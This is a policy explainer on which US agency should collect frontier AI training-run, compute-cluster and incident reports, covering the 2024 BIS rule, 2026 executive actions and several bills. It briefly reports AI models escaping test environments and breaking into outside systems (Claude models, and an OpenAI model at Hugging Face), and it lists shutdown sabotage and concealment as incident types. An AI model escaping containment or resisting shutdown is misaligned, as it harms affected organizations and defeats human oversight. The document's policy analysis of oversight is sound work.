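# Choosing the Federal Agency to Run Frontier AI Compute and Training-Run Reporting

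## What would be reported, and who collects it today

Frontier AI models are the largest and most expensive AI systems, and only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. No federal statute requires those companies to tell the US government when they train such a model, which machines they use, or what the finished model can do. Congress is considering such a requirement. A reporting law needs an agency to receive the reports, check them and act against companies that file late, falsely or not at all. People disagree about which agency should do this, and the answer depends partly on what the reports would contain.

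### Compute, training runs, thresholds and clusters

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. People in the field also use the word for the hardware. The House Science Committee (2026), in the charter for a hearing on AI policy, used it for computing power, "such as semiconductors specialized for training or using AI". A training run is the process in which a model learns from data, as software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers until its output improves. A computing cluster is a large group of AI chips networked so that they can work together on one training run.

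Recent federal proposals usually set the threshold above which a duty applies at 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days at full speed. Chips in real runs spend much of their time waiting for data, so at a third of full speed the same run would take about five weeks. No university laboratory or small start-up works on that scale, which is one reason some lawmakers favour a compute threshold. Another is that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins. The weakness is that compute measures effort rather than danger, and a smaller, efficiently trained model may be just as dangerous as one above the threshold.

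### Three kinds of information

A regime could collect reports on training runs that are planned or under way. A developer would state how much compute the run will use, when and where it will take place, and how the company will protect the trained model from theft. These are the only reports that can reach the government before a model exists. They would also contain trade secrets, such as the training schedule, that would be useful to competitors.

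Reports on clusters would cover the number and type of chips, their location and their owner. Many developers rent computing power instead of buying it, so the owner and the user are often different firms. An agency that received reports from both could check them against each other. Some developers also rent computing power abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented restricted chips in overseas data centers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

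The remaining category is capability test results and incidents. The public now learns of incidents when a company decides to disclose them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own. In an October 2026 letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote that companies and security researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents. The letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. A count that large must include many trivial events, which somebody would have to separate from the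 serious ones.

### Where the candidates sit

The executive branch consists mainly of departments, each under a secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss. Departments contain bureaus and agencies with narrower jobs. A few commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission, are outside the departments, and Congress has tried to protect their members from removal at will. The six candidates to run a reporting regime are spread across this structure.

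| Candidate | Where it sits | What kind of body it is | Main oversight committees (House; Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Commerce Department | Bureau that licenses and polices exports | Foreign Affairs; Banking |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Testing center in a standards laboratory | Science; Commerce |
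| New office | Commerce Department | Does not exist yet | Depends on the bill |
| Department of Energy | A department of its own | Department with national laboratories and supercomputers | Energy and Commerce, Science; Energy and Natural Resources |
| Department of Homeland Security | A department of its own | Department that contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Homeland Security; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
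| New independent agency | Outside the departments | Does not exist yet; probably a commission | Depends on the bill |

Three of the six would put the reports under the Secretary of Commerce, though the bodies have little in common. CAISI tests advanced American and foreign models and has no regulatory role, while BIS is a regulator. The Energy Department approaches AI through scientific research. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) assigns it to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and datasets into a single AI platform for research. Recent documents also use another name for CAISI. Cantwell and Rounds call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, presumably because President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial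 intelligence".

### What exists in December 2026

All federal reporting is now voluntary. President Biden's October 2023 executive order called for compulsory reporting, and BIS proposed a rule in 2024 to carry it out, but President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and the rule never took effect. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

The main instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyberattack and defense capabilities, with no reference to compute. Several agencies were to build a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. A developer that wants to take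 part can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when selected outside organizations get the model, which can be well before the public does.

This covers only a small part of the three kinds of information. Officials see a model's cyber capabilities if its developer volunteers, but they get no notice of training runs and no register of clusters. Trump also wrote into the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. That clause limits how agencies can interpret the order but does not bind Congress, and a duty to report is lighter than a duty to obtain permission. Still, the clause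 gives some idea of what this president would be willing to sign.

Under the order, the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA lead the work on frontier models. They consult Commerce, through NIST, among others. The order does not mention BIS or the Energy Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to join, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for its part of the work in the 2027 budget. The report adds that the administration has not relied only on the voluntary framework, since it has also required Anthropic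 to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Officials finished the framework in early August, a White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Only developers and researchers who need the criteria for covered models receive them, the Croatian news site tportal reports in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios. Outsiders cannot tell how many models the government has examined under the framework or whether any developer has not taken part.

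#### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The June order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. Companies and agencies send it vulnerabilities that AI tools have found in ordinary software, so that the flaws can be confirmed, checked for duplicates and patched. It does not collect reports on training runs or compute clusters. Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse can coordinate repairs but cannot order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

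The AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse has been running in some form since the summer. In August, CISA and the Treasury released its software, which screens incoming reports and opens cases in CISA's existing disclosure platform (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). Experts who spoke to Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but said the clearinghouse could help organizations decide what to patch first.

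Gold Eagle shows what goes wrong when officials launch an intake system before settling its rules. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run the system day to day or how it would protect sensitive submissions. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) adds that the main legal protections for companies that share such information were authorized by Congress only through September 30, 2026, and it advises companies to weigh the legal consequences before sharing anything. Lawyers would give the same advice to a developer asked to hand over its training plans.

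#### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to set up controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all three. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The accord does add that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

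The signatories met administration officials on December 3 and accepted some deadlines, listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. As of early December, most of this is still to be set up. Even when all four steps are complete, the reports will go only to the company's own board and not to a federal agency, although the auditors' findings are close to what an agency would want to read.

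#### The task force

Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four runs a body in Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, where five of the six candidates would sit.

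The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, and it will look at existing ways of reporting AI breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which draws on Reuters. The deadline is February 1, 2027, counting from the October 4 announcement. The review covers what agencies can do with their existing powers, so it may well stop short of proposing compulsory reporting. The Justice Department has a separate task force with nearly the same name that coordinates prosecutions and civil cases involving AI.

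### Why the choice is open

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, by margins that Lau and colleagues put at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take their seats in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Trump stays in office for two more years, and Senate Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills and eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Any reporting law will therefore need some Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature, so the choice of agency is open to negotiation.

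Current bills and frameworks disagree on who should lead, variously naming the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of Homeland Security, NIST or a new independent agency. Lawmakers also disagree on whether to impose a duty at all. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants compulsory testing before release, told an audience in November that whether safeguards should be mandatory or voluntary was a central disagreement in AI policy, MeriTalk reported.

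Congressional committees have a stake in the choice because each oversees particular agencies. Giving the reports to BIS would strengthen a different pair of committees than giving them to CISA. Gottheimer's bill would have Commerce write the rules and the NSA examine the models, and House leaders sent it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. A new committee solely for AI could avoid this problem. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined as recently as October to rule one out, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the December 1 Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports the idea.

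## What the agency would have to do

The rule that BIS proposed on September 11, 2024 is the closest the federal government has come to compulsory reporting on frontier AI. To draft it, BIS had to settle most of the practical questions a reporting law raises, such as who files, how often, and what happens when an answer is incomplete. Companies, trade groups and researchers then commented on the weak points. Together, the proposal and the comments describe the work the agency would have to do, whichever one Congress chooses.

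### The 2024 proposed rule

BIS relied on two authorities for the proposal it published in the Federal Register (2024). In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect the reports. The power to compel them came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, partly to judge whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier order had delegated that power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS.

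Until then BIS had used section 705 mainly for one-off surveys of defense industries. Bullock (2024) pointed out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that an open-ended stream of reports was new. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the act is an emergency statute and that presidents should not use it in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defense production. Bullock thought this complaint was fair as policy but weak in law, since the act defines national defense broadly and does not rule out continuous surveys. No court ever decided the question. Bullock also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for changes to the rule without contesting the duty to report.

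A company had to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same duty applied to anyone acquiring, building or coming to possess a large computing cluster, which BIS defined as a set of machines that connect at more than 300 gigabits a second and have a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second for AI training. Connection speed matters because machines on slow links cannot work efficiently on one run. Biden's order had set the connection threshold at 100 gigabits a second and counted only machines in a single data center. BIS dropped the single-site condition, so a cluster spread over several buildings could count.

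Companies had to email notices by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing the covered activities they planned for the following six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company had 30 days to answer them. It had 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to respond to a request for clarification, though it could ask for more time on the latter. A company that had filed once and then had nothing more to report had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

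The questions had to cover four topics: training activity and the protection of the training process; who owns and holds the model weights (a trained model's numerical values) and how they are protected; the results of red-team tests, which try to draw out dangerous behavior; and anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security. BIS could also ask about other matters. All four topics concern models, although the rule covered clusters too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested in its comment adding a fifth topic for clusters. Owners would report the types and number of chips, power use, planned expansions, customers, and how they would shut the cluster down in an emergency. MIRI cited a fire at a French data center where cutting the electricity took three hours.

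BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) says that figure "vastly underestimates" the work, and *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the software industry group SIIA, makes the same complaint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) says each report would involve the teams for computing infrastructure, modeling, testing and sales forecasts, as well as lawyers for all of them. The 333 hours is the lowest average that BIS's numbers allow, because 15 was the top of its range; with five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.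 The Chamber misread it as the most BIS expected of any company. None of the three groups offered its own estimate.

In January 2024 BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes that survey as a pilot for the rule. Bullock predicted in October 2024 that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped them. BIS did not finish the rule after President Trump rescinded the order, and in February 2026 a regulatory tracking site still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal with no final rule. The rescission did not affect section 705, so as long as Congress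 keeps renewing the act, a later president could restart the reporting without a new law, and the next president could end it again. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, and the fate of the rule supports that advice.

### The duties, from first notice to penalty

#### Finding the companies that must report

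BIS relied on companies to come forward. An agency cannot tell who has failed to file unless it has its own list of who should. An estimate of "between zero and 15" suggests that BIS did not have a good list. To build one, officials would have to track chip sales, data center construction and electricity contracts. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, proposed a national registry of large groups of chips in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024). Chip makers would report large purchases, and data centers would report what they hold. MIRI also wanted cloud companies to identify some customers below the threshold, since a developer might divide its work to avoid reporting.

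The agency would need one way of counting operations. BIS settled one ambiguity by counting a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, which alone can double a run's total. CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to resolve the remaining ambiguities by adopting the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The agency would also have to keep the threshold up to date. MIRI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2024 would take about a tenth as much in December 2026 and would escape the reporting requirement. Critics of compute thresholds would rather judge models by their capabilities, and ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) recommended that BIS follow the capability-based approach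 in draft guidelines from NIST's AI safety institute. That approach works for finished models, but advance notice still depends on compute.

#### Receiving and protecting the filings

Several commenters objected to the choice of email. SIIA pointed out that if a company emails an encrypted file and then emails the password, anyone who breaks into the mailbox gets both. It preferred isolated storage and a portal, perhaps modeled on the one CISA uses to collect security attestations from software suppliers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked for end-to-end encryption, strict limits on who can open a filing, and defenses against phishing in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024).

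MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. The lowest would hold general information that poses little risk, and the middle would hold test results that selected agencies could see. The highest would hold training methods that competitors and foreign governments lack, the location of model weights, and details of security measures. MIRI compared the most valuable training methods to weapons designs. If officials accept that comparison, they will have to classify part of the archive, and the agency will need cleared staff, approved rooms and a separate network before the first filing arrives. One archive holding the methods of every leading American developer would also be a better target for spies than any single company.

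Section 705 bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. CCIA and the Chamber wanted BIS to add an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. A reporting law not based on the Defense Production Act would need its own confidentiality clause.

#### Checking the filings and asking questions

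To check a filing, the agency needs evidence from outside the company that filed it. It could compare an owner's count of chips with the maker's sales records and the site's electricity use. A cluster of 100,000 current chips draws well over 100 megawatts with cooling, and the utility will have a record of that. Chaudhry wanted developers to name the hardware they used for each run, so officials could match the run to a cluster. He also proposed standards for chips that can confirm their own location and use, which would take longer to arrive.

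Test results are harder to check because the developer chooses what to report. An average score can hide the one attempt in a thousand where the model gave working instructions for a weapon. Chaudhry therefore asked for raw data, the outliers developers discarded, and anonymous tester profiles that disclose conflicts of interest. He and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also wanted a separate reporting channel for employees. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed opening that channel to outside parties too.

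BIS set deadlines for companies to answer its follow-up questions but none for itself to send them, so a slow office would have delayed the whole process. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, according to Bullock, and SIIA warned that broad requests would overwhelm the agency with data. A fixed questionnaire is easier to compare across companies and harder for officials to abuse, but it will miss whatever its drafters did not foresee. The agency would probably need a short standard form and the right to ask further questions.

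#### Assessing and sharing the results

METR listed the evidence that BIS might request. The list includes scores on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges; studies that compare how well people plan a biological attack with and without a model's help; and a description of the company's security measured against five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Test results depend on how much time the model had, which tools it could use and how many attempts it made, so they mean little without those details. An analyst who has never run such a test will find it difficult to spot a weak one.

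METR also found a mistake that BIS had carried over from Biden's order into the proposed text. Companies were to describe the steps they had taken "to improve performance on these red-team tests", but a model that performs better on a test of help with biological weapons can be more dangerous.

Tests also go out of date. METR's 2024 list included SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited it and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. An agency that hired experts only once, to write a questionnaire, would be asking the wrong questions within two years.

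Other parts of government will need some of what the agency learns. MIRI thought BIS should pass dangerous-capability results to NIST's AI safety institute, now CAISI. IAPS recommended written criteria for what goes to whom and labels that would route groups of reports to particular agencies. It also suggested that BIS might act as a clearinghouse, sorting reports before passing them on. METR asked for guidelines on sharing both inside and outside BIS. Companies would want to read any such guidelines before they file, since each additional recipient raises the risk that their secrets leak.

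#### Enforcing the duty

A company may file late, leave something out, lie, or not file at all. Section 705 lets the government investigate with subpoenas, inspections and sworn testimony, but the proposed rule contained no inspection program. The section's maximum criminal fine is $10,000, which is negligible for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations. It also allows up to a year in prison, which an executive who signs a false report might take more seriously. Congress could set larger fines in a new law, but the agency would still have to be willing to impose them on companies whose cooperation the rest of the government wants.

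### How a training run could slip between reports

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations a second, as fast as the 100,000-chip example described earlier, would need about five weeks for a run of 10^26 operations at a realistic pace. Suppose a developer files its notice on January 15, decides on January 20 to train a new model, and starts on February 1. The run ends around March 8, and the next notice is due 38 days later, on April 15. If BIS sends its questions the same day and the developer uses its full 30 days, the answers arrive on May 15. By then the model has existed for almost ten weeks, and the developer has met every deadline.

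BIS explained that reports would cover the past quarter as well as the next six months, but the proposed regulation would require companies to identify activities "planned in the six months following notification". A lawyer could argue that a run that began and ended between two notices did not have to appear in either. A larger cluster makes this gap easier to use, since one ten times as fast could finish the same run in 28 hours at full rate.

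Most runs of this size take months to prepare, so an honest developer would usually list them in advance. The gap between reports matters for sudden decisions and for developers who time their runs to avoid notice. MIRI warned that companies might start risky runs right after filing. It wanted companies to give notice within about a week of any departure from their reported plans, and it wanted the interval between reports to shrink as training runs get shorter. Chaudhry asked for notice within a week of any unforeseen capability, and IAPS wanted BIS to be able to request reports between quarterly filings.

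Industry, by contrast, wanted less frequent reports. CCIA and SIIA asked for them once or twice a year, the Chamber wanted them annually, and Anthropic, according to Bullock, asked for twice a year. With a six-month look-ahead, an annual report would leave half of each year without any advance notice. A report every six months would cover the full year but leave no overlap to catch changes of plan. A short notice before each covered run, with a full report twice a year, would address most of both complaints. It would also give the agency a small, steady flow of notices to read, which affects how many people it needs.

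### How many filings, and how many people

BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow from its 2024 estimate, so this section assumes there are now 25. Twenty have something to report each quarter, and ten are developers who send six notices a year, between quarterly reports, about new runs, changed plans or incidents. Each set of answers needs one round of corrections or clarification. The agency also checks every company's claims against outside evidence and inspects ten sites a year. The hours per item are assumptions, since no agency has done this work.

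| Task | Number a year | Staff hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly notices | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Sets of answers to the agency's questions | 80 | 120 | 9,600 |
| Corrections and clarifications | 80 | 30 | 2,400 |
| Notices between quarters | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Checks against outside evidence | 25 companies | 200 | 5,000 |
| Site inspections | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 320 filings | | 21,800 |

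At 1,600 working hours a year, that is about 14 analysts and inspectors. The agency would also need staff whose number hardly depends on the volume of filings: perhaps six for security and computer systems, five lawyers and investigators, three to maintain the thresholds and questionnaire, and five managers and support staff. The total is about 33, or about 46 with twice as many companies.

This estimate could be too low if incident reports reach the tens of thousands that Senators Cantwell and Rounds mentioned. If the agency received 30,000 in a year and each took half an hour to sort, it would need nine more people for sorting alone. A narrow legal definition of a reportable incident would therefore save a good deal of work. Testing models in-house, as CAISI does, would also cost extra.

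An office of 30 to 50 people is small by federal standards, and any of the six candidate agencies could accommodate it. The difficulty is recruiting people who hold a security clearance and can read a training plan or judge a biological test.

### Four criteria for a candidate agency

Technical capacity is the ability to understand a filing without the filer's help. The agency needs it to maintain thresholds, question developers and interpret tests. One sign of this capacity is the share of technical posts that are vacant and how long the agency takes to fill them. Another is whether its staff have tested a frontier model and found something the developer had missed. A third is whether the agency has enough compute to repeat a developer's test.

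Security clearance infrastructure is the cleared staff, approved rooms and networks, and vetting system an agency needs to hold classified material. Vetting takes months, so an agency's current capacity matters more than its plans. The tests are how many of its staff hold Top Secret clearances, whether the analysts who would read the filings already work near a classified room and network, and what auditors concluded after its most recent breaches. The audit findings also matter for protecting unclassified trade secrets.

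An agency's enforcement culture shows in its record against the firms it oversees. The size of its penalties relative to the offenders' revenue and the number of its inspections and subpoenas are more informative than the number of penalties over the past five years. It also matters whether any of the penalized firms were large American companies, because an agency that fines only small or foreign firms has not shown that it would confront a leading AI developer. An agency without the legal power to fine can be judged by how fully it has used the powers it does have.

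Political exposure is how easily a president, a cabinet secretary, Congress or the regulated firms can redirect, underfund or stop the agency's work. Useful tests are how often the agency has changed heads in the past five years, including acting heads; whether its budget fell after it angered someone powerful; and whether a secretary or the White House has reversed its decisions in individual cases. Some exposure is proper, because voters should be able to change a policy by changing the government, as happened to the 2024 rule, but an intervention that spares one company is much harder to defend.

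## The agencies named in bills before Congress

Since late 2024, members of Congress and one AI company have proposed at least seven plans to make frontier developers report to the federal government. Five rely on the Commerce Department, one on the Energy Department and one on Homeland Security. Commerce's role varies widely among the five. In one plan it reviews models itself, and in others it collects incident reports, writes rules for another agency's reviews, sets standards, or asks a court to act.

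None of the seven bills, as published or as the press has described them, includes the regular advance notice of training runs that BIS proposed in 2024. Only the oldest would require owners of large computing clusters to register them. A lawmaker who wants either requirement would have to add it, whichever agency the bill names.

### A review office in Commerce

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act on December 19, 2024, with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It died about two weeks later, when that Congress ended. The findings in U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) give the sponsors' reasons: advanced AI could help people develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, and witnesses had told a Senate subcommittee that the government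 might lack the authority to respond. The findings do not explain why Commerce should be the department that responds.

AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the rest of the text. Commerce would have had 180 days to open an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a new under secretary, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The under secretary would have needed national security experience. Eight other bodies, including BIS, CISA, the Energy Department and the NSA, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The under secretary could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, slightly more than the 33 to 46 staff estimated above for a reporting office alone. The bill would have authorized $50 million, which Congress would still have had to appropriate.

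Cluster owners would have reported only the location and owner of each large data center. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have verified the identity of foreign customers and reported their methods to the office. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have reported on their red-team testing and security measures. Before releasing a model, they would have run a test designed by the office and submitted the results. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review the model and could have banned its release. A company that violated the requirements would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released a banned model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

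The drafting left two gaps. The definition covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a developer could have argued that the law did not apply to a model still in training or used only in-house. The text also prohibited a model's release only after the office had banned it. Nothing in it clearly stopped a company from submitting its results and releasing the model during the 90-day review, although the Secretary of Commerce could have closed that gap by regulation. A developer could also appeal a ban to the secretary, who was free to change the decision.

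### Testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) chose the Department of Energy instead in September 2025. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to start a program that tests models trained with more than 10^26 operations, partly in classified settings. Developers would have to take part and, if the secretary asked, hand over the model's code, training data, weights and details of how they trained it. No company could release a covered model without complying, and fines would start at $1 million a day with no upper limit.

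The bill would give the department deep access to a few models but no steady flow of filings. Developers would provide information on request, so officials would first have to know which companies to ask, and the bill gives them no register of clusters or notices to help. It also provides no subpoena power, inspections, procedure for imposing the fine, or confidentiality clause of its own. The department could end up holding the weights of every leading American model, protected only by general law and classification rules.

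The program must study incidents that range well beyond the Energy Department's usual work. They include loss of control and weaponization by foreign adversaries, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which physicists at a weapons laboratory have no particular skill in judging.

Hawley and Blumenthal seem to regard the Energy Department as a temporary home for the program, which would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan could recommend a new office or agency. It would also have to cover continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud use, so the sponsors have left the question of cluster reporting to a later law.

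Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), from a blog on security regulation, points out that the bill gives Energy no formal power to regulate developers. It argues that requiring developers to supply information or face a fine is still a regulatory scheme, and would be certain to grow into an active one. "Certain" is too strong, given the expiry date and the rule that Congress must approve any new definition of a covered system. But an agency that can keep a model off the market by finding its developer uncooperative already has considerable regulatory power. The blog also notes that the bill provides no new money, so the department would have to pay for testing out of existing programs.

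The sponsors' public statements are about the need for a watchdog. In remarks quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Blumenthal wanted "a federal entity" to scrutinize the models, and Hawley wanted Congress and the public to be better informed. Neither said what the Energy Department in particular could contribute.

### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

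Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 23, 2026. The bill would add a section to the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would act "through the Director" of CISA. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and cut off users, and would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

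If the secretary determined, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred, the department could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the company could take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington. Officials could issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and inspect sites to check that a company had obeyed. Fines would run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. Unlike the Energy bill, this one would exempt what companies submit from public records laws. Of the proposals with a published text, this bill would give its agency the most complete enforcement tools.

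Coverage depends on dollar amounts rather than the number of operations. The computing used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. At $2 an hour per chip, the five-week run on 100,000 chips described earlier would cost about $170 million and pass the first test. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the threshold measured in operations rises automatically.

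The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), gives two examples of why the law is needed. An OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking skills. The release claims the bill addresses both problems, but as drafted it would probably cover neither.

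An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the model got out. The revenue condition is harder to overcome, because an unreleased model earns nothing. As for Anthropic, the bill's list of incidents covers sabotage of a shutdown, deaths or large losses, concealment, and loss of control, but not dangerous skill alone. The secretary could redefine the covered companies and systems by rule, but only Congress could change the list of incidents.

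### Commerce with a partner, a judge or a laboratory

Four weeks before he joined Lieu, Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 25, 2026, which would send reports to a different department. Developers would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), Commerce would decide which models to cover, after consulting developers and other experts, and would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. Moran's stated aim was to make sure the government "has the information needed to act quickly". Seven days is a short time to work out what happened, so the first reports would often be incomplete and the agency would need staff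 to follow them up.

The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on November 10, 2026, would divide the work between Commerce and the NSA. Commerce would write the regulations. The NSA would examine each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline. This exception would protect companies from agency delays, but it would also let models through unexamined if there were too few reviewers. Gottheimer, who sits on the House Intelligence Committee, defended putting the government in charge by saying that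 outside testing firms lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

#### The draft that sends Commerce to a judge

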